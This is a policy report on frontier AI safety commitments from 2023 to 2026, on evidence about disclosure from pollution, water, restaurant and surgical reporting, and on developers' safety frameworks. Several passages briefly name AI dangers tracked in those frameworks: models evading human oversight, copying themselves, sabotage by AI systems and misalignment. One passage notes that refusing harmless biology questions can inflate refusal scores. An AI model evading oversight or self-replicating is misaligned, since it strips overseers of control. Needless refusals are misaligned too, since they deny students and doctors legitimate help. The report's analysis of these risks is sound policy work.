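# Frontier AI safety commitments and public reporting on dangerous capabilities

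## What have AI developers promised to measure and disclose?

In frontier AI safety commitments, the companies that build the most capable AI models publicly promise to test them for abilities that could help someone do great harm, to put protections in place, and to tell the public about both. Seven American companies made such promises to the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies from four regions made a more detailed set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and thirteen made a narrower set in New Delhi in February 2026. All three sets are voluntary, although California and the European Union now require some of the same reporting.

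### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. General-purpose means that it can do many kinds of tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing software and interpreting charts, so a chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays. A model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones are developed.

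A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could substantially help someone cause severe harm. One example is the ability to find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a city's water pumps and write the code to exploit it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compares twelve companies' policies. The dangers these policies most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some cover large-scale persuasion.

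Testers look for such abilities with a *capability evaluation*, which may be as simple as a set of exam questions. An exam score doesn't show how much the model would help a real person. That help is called *uplift*, and it is measured by how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 20% complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The measured uplift depends on which tools are used for comparison. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, uses the tools available in 2021. A company that compared each new model with last year's models could report a small uplift every time while the total kept growing.

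A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add protections or hold back a model. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The protections, called *safeguards*, make misuse harder. One example is a filter that blocks questions about growing a pathogen.

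*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model may fail to break into a practice computer in one attempt with a basic prompt and no tools, but succeed with ten attempts, a better prompt and hacking tools. Testers who stop after the first attempt will underestimate it. Testers also can't tell whether a model that refuses a task could have done it, so developers often test a *helpful-only model*, a version without the trained refusals.

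Developers describe their testing in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy: which dangers it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. A *system card*, which some developers call a model card or model report, accompanies a particular model. It might report that the model solved 30 of 40 hacking exercises and that the developer switched on a filter before release. An *external evaluator* is a government institute or outside private organisation that tests the model or reviews the developer's claims. Some findings pose an *information hazard*, meaning that publishing them would help someone cause harm. An example is a list of exactly which steps in making a toxin a model explains correctly.

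### Measurement, monitoring and mitigation

A developer can report on measurement, monitoring and mitigation. Measurement covers what the model can do, and most of it takes place before release. Monitoring covers what users do with the model after release. For example, a developer might report how many accounts it closed because users tried to write malicious software. Mitigation covers what stops misuse, and a developer might report the share of harmful requests that a filter catches.

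Different safety claims need different evidence. A model may be safe to release because it knows too little biology to help anyone cause harm, and an exam score can support that claim. The score is nearly useless if the model knows a great deal and is safe only because its filter works. In that case, readers need to know how hard testers tried to get past the filter. Only monitoring can show whether anyone is attempting misuse.

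The White House and Seoul texts deal at length with measurement and mitigation but contain little about publishing figures on misuse. The New Delhi text covers data about users, but for economic purposes.

### The promises from 2023 to 2026

Two of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) bear directly on dangerous capabilities. The companies promised internal and external *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They would give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack, the control of physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and bias, but the list does not include persuasion. They also promised to publish a report, now usually called a system card, with each significant new model. The report would cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness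 and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. They would publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

These promises apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The text does not say whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a model is released. The first reading covers practically every leading model since, while under the second a company would not have to report on a new model that trails a rival's. Fortune (2023) observed at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence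 Companies* (2023).

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai brought the number to twenty in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Chinese industry also made a domestic pledge in similar language, promising to red-team models and be open about what they can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this pledge as a possible basis for convergence.

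By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the focus had shifted away from AI safety. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted fifteen references to AI safety in the declaration that governments signed at the first summit, in Britain in 2023, and none in the Delhi declaration. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that policymakers could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. The usage findings are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026).

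Both promises could have addressed severe risk, since usage data might include attempts at misuse, and a filter that works in English may miss the same request in Tagalog. But the companies gave other reasons for making them. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He complained that delegates in the corridors had urgently discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The article also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the language promise as a "massive step forward" but warned that it could become box-checking, because many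 languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test.

Severe risk returned to the agenda in September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It provides for independent audits, a board-level committee to review progress, and internal controls that track a model's capabilities and behaviour. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* noted that nobody had announced a means of enforcing it. In December 2026, Microsoft and several of the same companies agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traced the principles to a meeting with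 King Charles III two months earlier.

### The eight Seoul paragraphs

Of the 2023, 2024 and New Delhi promises, only the 2024 ones, made at Seoul, include thresholds and an undertaking to hold a model back. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives the full text. In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They may change their approach if they explain the change in public. The companies do not define "severe risks", but a separate statement by governments at the same summit gave examples. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* summarises these as AI helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI being able to evade human oversight.

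Paragraph I commits the companies to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessments should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.

In paragraph II of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, developers promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. They must explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end of the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

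That condition is more important than its place in a closing note suggests, but it is incomplete because the text does not specify who should be able to make the assessment. Anyone with the model and the exercises could check a hypothetical threshold of 80% on a named set of hacking exercises. But one of Microsoft's thresholds, which METR reproduces, is "meaningful uplift" to an expert's ability to develop a new weapon, and two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results meet it. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. This argument has some merit, since a benchmark score may have little to do with real harm, but qualitative thresholds make it hard for an outsider to show that a model has crossed the line.

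The note also lets companies define thresholds by capability, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting of use. A model that is capable enough will cross a capability threshold even if the company adds a filter, but it may stay below a risk threshold if the company has enough confidence in that filter.

The companies promise in paragraph III to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, including changes to the model's behaviour and security for unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights need security because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters.

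Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in the document. The companies will set out what they do when a model reaches a threshold, and develop or deploy it further only if, by their own assessment, the remaining risk is below that threshold. In the worst case, they promise to stop work on the model and not release it if mitigations "cannot be applied" to bring the risk below the threshold. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed this commitment in the UK government's announcement and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

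The company itself decides whether it has met its commitments. If a model crosses a biological threshold, for example, the developer can add a filter, test it, conclude that the *residual risk* (what remains once the safeguards are in place) is low enough, and release the model. This keeps the promise even if nobody outside the company agrees. The words "cannot be applied" also allow a company to argue that it need not stop training today if it expects to find an adequate safeguard next month. The company may also revise the threshold, provided it gives its reasons publicly.

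In paragraphs V and VI, the signatories promise to keep investing in better assessments and safeguards, and to assign people, responsibilities and resources to the work.

In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the first six paragraphs, except where openness would add to the risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give fuller details to trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

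Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. A company should not publish working instructions for making a pathogen, and it has a fair claim to keep its training methods from competitors. But the scope of the exceptions is unclear. The proportionality test may apply to both, or only to commercial secrets, in which case any increase in risk, however slight, would justify withholding information. Under either reading, the company decides what to withhold, and it has not promised to indicate where it has done so. Readers of a short report may be unable to tell whether the developer withheld a test result or never ran the test.

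In paragraph VIII, the companies commit to explaining "how, if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. That disclosure would have some value, since readers could discount the company's claims accordingly, but paragraph VIII gives nobody a right of access. The companies go a little further in the preamble, where they affirm external red-teaming as a current best practice.

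### What the Seoul text leaves open

The companies' eight paragraphs of commitments do not specify which evaluations to run, how much elicitation is enough, how skilled the testers should be, or how long they should have. Two developers could test equally capable models by different methods, reach opposite conclusions about the same danger, and both comply. The companies had reason to leave the methods open, since the 2023 commitments had already described safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a method written down in May 2024 might have been obsolete within a year. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards, which implies that none existed yet.

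The Seoul commitments also lack a common format for reports, although voluntary schemes can use one. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, which grew out of a separate international code of conduct, gives organisations a shared structure for describing how they manage AI risks, and companies fill it in by choice. The Seoul signatories set a date for their safety frameworks but no timetable for reporting on individual models.

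The Frontier AI Safety Commitments include no penalty for breaking them, even for missing the Paris deadline to publish a framework, and they don't provide for a body that could find a company in breach. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

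## How is disclosure supposed to reduce risk, and has it done so in other industries?

The Seoul commitments carry no penalty for breaking them, so they depend on what people do with the information that developers publish. Governments have used disclosure for decades to reduce pollution, food poisoning, unsafe drinking water and surgical deaths. Economists have had much longer to study the results of those policies than anyone has had to study reports on AI.

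### From a published result to less harm

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises. A researcher reads the method, notices that the testers made little effort to draw out the model's full ability, and repeats the test more thoroughly. This time the model solves 15. The developer now knows that it needs stronger safeguards. This works only if the report describes the method, the researcher can use the same version of the model, and the developer is willing to act on the correction. A correction also does little good once a newer model has replaced the one in the report.

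Customers, investors and employees can also react. A bank might choose the model whose filter withstood attacks longest, a pension fund might sell its shares in a company with a poor record, and an engineer might refuse to work on a release. They need results they can compare between companies, and the bank needs an acceptable alternative. They also need a reason to care, which is less obvious for dangerous capabilities than for most product defects. Someone who buys a car with bad brakes may die in it, but a drug company that buys a model able to explain how to culture a pathogen will probably never be the victim, and may prefer that model because the same knowledge helps its own scientists. Investors may care more if they expect lawsuits or regulation.

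A public promise can make it harder for a company to back down. If a company has announced that it won't release a model that scores above a certain level, managers who want to release one anyway must explain themselves to journalists, officials and their own staff. This only works if the promise is precise enough for people to tell when the company has broken it, and if the embarrassment of breaking it would be worse for the company than delaying the release. The Seoul text makes backing down easier by letting companies change their approach, but they must still explain why.

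Disclosure can let companies copy good practice from their rivals. A small developer that reads how a larger one tests its own filter by attacking it can run the same attacks without inventing them. But the disclosure must include practical detail, which companies often regard as a commercial secret.

Disclosure also gives lawmakers evidence. If several developers report that their models have doubled the share of novices who complete a difficult laboratory procedure, a legislature has grounds to require stronger safeguards. Lawmakers need figures they can interpret and compare from year to year, and they need developers to keep reporting even when a bad result might lead to regulation. This is a weakness of the voluntary system, because developers have more reason to leave things out when lawmakers make better use of the reports.

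Any of these reactions can influence a developer before it publishes anything. A company that expects journalists to write about a weak filter may fix the filter first.

### Why silence should count against a company

According to an economic argument known as *unravelling*, companies will voluntarily disclose nearly everything as long as they can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a box of apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller says only that there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty.

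The same reasoning works with several sellers. Suppose five AI developers sell otherwise similar models to businesses, and each has tested its filter on the same 100 harmful requests. The filters stopped 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 requests. Customers know these five scores but not which developer has which, and they will pay $1 a month for each request they expect a filter to stop.

If nobody publishes, customers assume that every developer scored the average, 70, and pay each one $70. The developer that scored 90 can raise its price by $20 by publishing, and the one that scored 80 can raise its price by $10, so both publish. The three silent developers now average 60, and customers will pay them only $60, so the developer that scored 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 55, so the developer that scored 60 also publishes. The last one can stay silent, but customers will still know that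 it scored 50.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result with a salesman who can report or conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom noted that the two parties could equally be a regulated firm and its regulator.

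If the argument held for AI, readers would assume the worst about whatever was missing. A law against false statements would then leave little need for laws that require disclosure, and the exceptions in the Seoul text would matter much less. But the argument depends on strong assumptions. Grossman assumed that buyers could check the seller's statements at no cost, and Milgrom assumed that communication was free and that the buyer could detect any withholding.

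### When a company can afford to stay silent

Publishing usually has a cost, perhaps because the report gives competitors useful details. If that cost is equivalent to $6 for each of the five developers, the process stops before all of them publish. The developer that scored 60 could raise its price by only $5 if it published, so neither it nor the developer that scored 50 publishes. Publishing some results also poses an information hazard, which gives a company a respectable reason for silence and makes it harder for readers to infer the worst.

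The argument fails more completely when nobody can check the claims. The developer that scored 50 can then announce a 90, customers learn to ignore all announced scores, and everyone is back at $70. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which any jeweller can check, with a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because it doesn't specify what "best" means. A developer's statement that its model gives no "meaningful uplift" has much the same problem. A score on 100 fixed requests is easier to check, but if the requests are public, the developer can train its filter to stop those 100 and little else.

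Grossman proposed guarantees as a solution for qualities that buyers can't verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can guarantee to repair any that break down. Buyers will conclude that a maker who offers less than a full guarantee is trying to mislead them about quality, so even a maker of bad cars does best to offer a full one. An AI developer could in principle promise to pay for the damage if its model helped someone carry out an attack. But breakdowns are common and easy to observe, while a severe attack would be rare, hard to trace to a particular model and possibly too expensive for any company to cover.

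A company can also avoid testing its filter. Suppose there are now ten developers, two with filters at each quality level (90, 80, 70, 60 and 50), and only one of each pair has run the test. The three that scored 90, 80 and 70 publish their results. The other seven stay silent. Five of them never ran the test and have filters that would average 70, while the other two scored 60 and 50. Customers can't tell these seven apart, so they expect each filter to be about average for the group, which is 66. The developer that scored 50 can therefore charge $66. A developer that suspects its filter is poor has little reason to find out, particularly if a bad result could surface later in a lawsuit. Requiring companies to publish every test they run would not solve this, and might make it worse, unless they also had to run the tests.

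Disclosure also depends on how the audience interprets silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game where one player could reveal private information to another or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they repeatedly received feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about receivers' behaviour were accurate on average, and those who expected more credulous receivers withheld more. Withholding was therefore a sensible strategy against these receivers.

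These were players in a simple game, and an investment bank might be harder to fool. But unravelling has also been incomplete in a real market. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues examined inspections there from 2007 to 2013 in *Incomplete Disclosure* and found that only 58% of inspections after the change led to a grade online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as the theory would suggest. But among restaurants with an A, the cleaner ones disclosed less often.

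Bederson and colleagues thought the best explanation was a mixture of signalling and *countersignalling*, in which someone shows confidence by not bothering to prove their quality. The owner of a well-known restaurant may feel that displaying a grade would group it with places that need one. A diner who follows the theory and assumes the worst about a restaurant that doesn't display a grade will sometimes avoid one of the cleanest kitchens in the city. Similarly, a missing result in an AI report could mean that the developer did badly, didn't run the test or didn't think it had anything to prove.

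### Getting people to use the information

Even a complete and truthful report may go unread. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil compared eighteen major disclosure policies, including nutrition labels, school report cards and rankings of how easily cars roll over, and concluded that they are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. To succeed, a policy has to complete what they call an *action cycle*. People have to notice and understand the information, then use it in a decision they were going to make anyway. The organisation that disclosed it has to notice the change in their behaviour and respond by reducing the harm rather than, say, improving its advertising.

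*Targeting Transparency*, by Weil, Graham and Fung, gives calorie counts on American menus as an example of how disclosure is supposed to work. A customer deciding what to eat sees that a sandwich contains 1,100 calories and orders something else. If enough customers do the same, the restaurant notices that sales of the sandwich have fallen and changes the recipe. If the restaurant had put the number in an annual report instead, few customers would have seen it before ordering.

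*Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment in San Francisco that suggests presentation makes a measurable difference. The researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores where people were already looking for restaurants. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% compared with those for restaurants with higher scores, and by a further 9% when the researchers added a warning for poor scores only. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, so the final step of the cycle seems to have worked too.

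A long system card published the day a model goes on sale is more like the annual report than the menu. A few specialists may read it closely and pass on what they find, which could be enough if customers, journalists or officials listen. Otherwise the cycle stops at the first step.

### Evidence from mandatory disclosure

The best-known example is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, manufacturing plants that release more than a set amount of any listed toxic chemical have had to report the quantity to the Environmental Protection Agency, which puts the figures in a public database. The law didn't limit releases or require plants to cut them. Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999.

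Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that when the agency released the first figures in June 1989, newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution, and the share prices of reporting companies fell by more than market movements would explain. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day of the release later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. Together the studies document most of an action cycle, in which figures are published, investors respond and companies pollute less.

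These findings don't prove that publication caused the overall decline. Nobody had kept a national record of these releases before the inventory began, so there is no earlier trend to compare the decline with. A company that reported an unusually high figure in the first year might have reported a lower one later even if its share price had not moved. Other environmental rules also tightened over the same period. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), a study of oil refineries, described the effect of disclosure as "commonly believed" but still in need of testing, since the existing evidence came mainly from share prices.

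Later research partly supports this account. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and emitted less. Her explanation is that companies cut pollution in advance because they fear coverage. If she is right, the prospect of coverage can reduce emissions even when no article is written. Residents may also have paid attention. Sanders found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory expanded, whereas earlier research had found no effect on their behavior.

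Drinking water provides stronger evidence, because researchers could compare suppliers that faced different requirements. A 1996 law required American community water suppliers to send customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of the standards, and larger utilities had to mail it directly. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the larger utilities cut total violations by 30% to 44% as a result. For severe health violations, the reduction was 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard research group.

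Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) extended the work from one state to the whole country. They again found a significant reduction in violations, which lasted at least four years. They found no sign that suppliers had neglected less conspicuous standards to improve on the conspicuous ones. Suppliers' responses also did not differ by the wealth, race or politics of their customers.

This suggests that disclosure can work without consumer choice, since most households can't switch to another water company. Managers may have disliked having to write to their customers about a violation, or worried that regulators would take more interest, but the studies don't show which. The Transparency Policy Project found that the reports themselves had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, and noted that a 2011 review by the US Government Accountability Office was less optimistic than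 the Massachusetts study.

Restaurant hygiene grades looked for many years like the clearest success of disclosure. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade in 1998, and the share with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. There is evidence that inspectors became more lenient, which may account for some of that increase. But in 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had also fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California, which lenient grading can't explain.

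Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis of Los Angeles's restaurant grades with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report, and the effect on illness disappeared. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before grading began. When it ended, illness fell sharply in Los Angeles, and comparing the county with the whole of California made the fall look like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

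Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion in their reply. They confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They argued that the Los Angeles rule might also have affected neighbouring counties, which could explain the pattern. A region-wide outbreak is a simpler explanation, though theirs could be right. The reanalysis doesn't show that grades are useless, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that better statistical designs could not reliably detect even a substantial benefit.

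Disclosure seems to have done harm in heart surgery. New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how each hospital's or surgeon's patients fared after coronary bypass operations. A surgeon can improve such a record by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly Medicare patients to track outcomes for everyone at risk of needing surgery, including those who never had an operation. In a study of surgical patients alone, selecting healthier patients would have looked like better care.

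Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. The report cards did improve the matching of patients with hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients, and that the policy made society worse off "at least in the short run". Better adjustment for how ill the patients were, or more experience with the system, might have changed that result.

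### Evidence from voluntary schemes

All four of those policies make reporting a legal requirement. The 2023 and 2024 AI commitments are more like Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989, five years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on the environment, health and safety. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, observed that trade associations adopt them in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

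King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of Responsible Care were reducing their pollution more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined. This doesn't necessarily mean that joining made a company worse. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses several ways self-regulation can go wrong. Companies with poor records may be the keenest to join because they have the most to gain from a reassuring label. After joining, they can make less effort than they promised. And since the public tends to judge the industry as a whole, a company can benefit from its competitors' good behaviour without improving its own.

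Supporters of self-regulation had expected pressure from other members to overcome such temptations. King and Lenox concluded that this pressure could fail even in a powerful association, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. By 2002 the industry had changed the programme. Replying to the research in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme. King's article adds that effective programmes usually face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and have someone impartial to check whether members comply.

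King and Lenox could make their comparison because the Toxics Release Inventory already required companies to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the voluntary programme. Without those figures, the members' promises would have been much harder to test.

Voluntary disclosure sometimes does better. In parts of Los Angeles County, restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene grades, and their hygiene improved almost as much as where display was compulsory. However, they may have expected display to become compulsory for them too. The county also inspected the restaurants and calculated their grades by a standard method, so they controlled only whether to display the result. An AI company that reports voluntarily usually chooses the test, runs it, interprets the result and decides whether to publish it.

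### What carries over to AI

The problem with the surgical report cards applies most directly to AI. A developer that expects readers to judge it by a published score can choose an easier test, put less effort into elicitation or train a model to do well on that test alone. If readers judge it by the share of harmful requests its model refuses, it can raise that share by also refusing harmless biology questions, which makes the model less useful to students and doctors without making it much safer. Dranove and colleagues could detect patient selection because they had data on patients whom the report cards left out. To detect similar behavior by AI developers, outsiders would need comparable evidence, such as results from tests that the developer didn't choose.

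Disclosure has some advantages in the market for frontier models that it lacks in the market for sandwiches. There are few developers, and many of their customers are large companies that can employ people to read a system card. New models also appear every few months, which ought to supply the repeated feedback that Jin, Luca and Martin's players needed. But the experimenters told those players the hidden number after the fact, while an AI company's customers may never learn a result that the company left out.

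Disclosures about AI are harder to compare over time than disclosures about pollution or water quality. A tonne of benzene was the same amount in 1995 as in 1990, and a government decides how much lead in water counts as a violation. AI developers set their own thresholds and replace their tests when models become too capable for them. A shared set of tests would make comparison easier, though testers would have to keep updating it.

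Chemical companies don't advertise their toxic emissions, but an AI company may want to advertise a high score in finding software flaws, because customers can use the same ability to fix them. Publishing that score could win the company business and encourage rivals to match the capability. Safeguard test results are more comparable to emissions data, since a developer gains nothing from being known for a filter that is easy to bypass. If disclosure puts useful pressure on AI companies, it will probably do so mainly through reports of how well their safeguards work.

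Researchers won't be able to measure the benefit of disclosure by counting catastrophes. Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether restaurant grades had reduced foodborne illness, even though it puts people in hospital every year, because a handful of outbreaks dominated the data. A biological attack with an AI model's help would be far rarer than a salmonella outbreak, so researchers will have to study how disclosure changes what developers do.

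## What do developers' safety frameworks commit them to do?

Outsiders need to know what a developer promised to judge whether it has kept its word, and most of the detail is in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025.

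The table below compares the two. OpenAI uses "High" for a capability that makes an existing danger significantly worse and "Critical" for one that creates a new kind of danger. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that its maintainers don't yet know about.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research, especially into AI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
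| Lower biological threshold | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |
| Higher biological threshold | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons | Critical: with the model's help, an expert could create a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model could make a biological threat by itself if connected to equipment |
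| Cyber thresholds | None | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: it develops zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| What a threshold triggers | Anthropic keeps its present protections or extends them, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
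| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them |
| What the company publishes | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a note of each redaction | For major releases, the scope of testing, results, reasons for release and, above High, the safeguards |

The most obvious difference is that version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, which METR listed among the dangers covered by version 2.2. Anthropic's Risk Reports only have to cover dangers that have thresholds, so the company could omit cyberattack and still comply.

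OpenAI tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It removed persuasion in 2025 because it judged that persuasion didn't meet those criteria. Manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote it to explain how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

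Like OpenAI, Anthropic measures uplift against a fixed date, at least for its higher biological threshold. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compares against a world with no AI models better than those of 2023, so help that a 2023 chatbot could already give doesn't count towards Anthropic's threshold.

### Five other frameworks

METR reproduced parts of the other companies' frameworks in December 2025. The next table gives the position at that date.

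| Developer | Dangers covered | Form of the thresholds | What the company may halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels", described in words | Release and development |
| Meta | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | How far a model would "uniquely enable" a described threat | Release and development |
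| Microsoft | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattack; advanced autonomy | Four levels from low to critical, described in words | Release and development |
| Amazon | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattack; automated AI research | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Release |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattack; loss of control | Numerical | Release |

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind's policy is the broadest of the five. It defines each Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. A model reaches the first biological level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

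Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, expected deaths rise by ten a year. Readers could disagree about whether that increase is severe, because it adds only ten expected deaths a year but doubles the chance of a massacre. Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, so the formula is less exact than it appears.

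Meta's framework starts from harmful outcomes and works backwards to the abilities they would require. In one of its scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which could weaken the promise. If a rival's model already makes the same scenario possible, Meta can argue that its own model hasn't reached the threshold.

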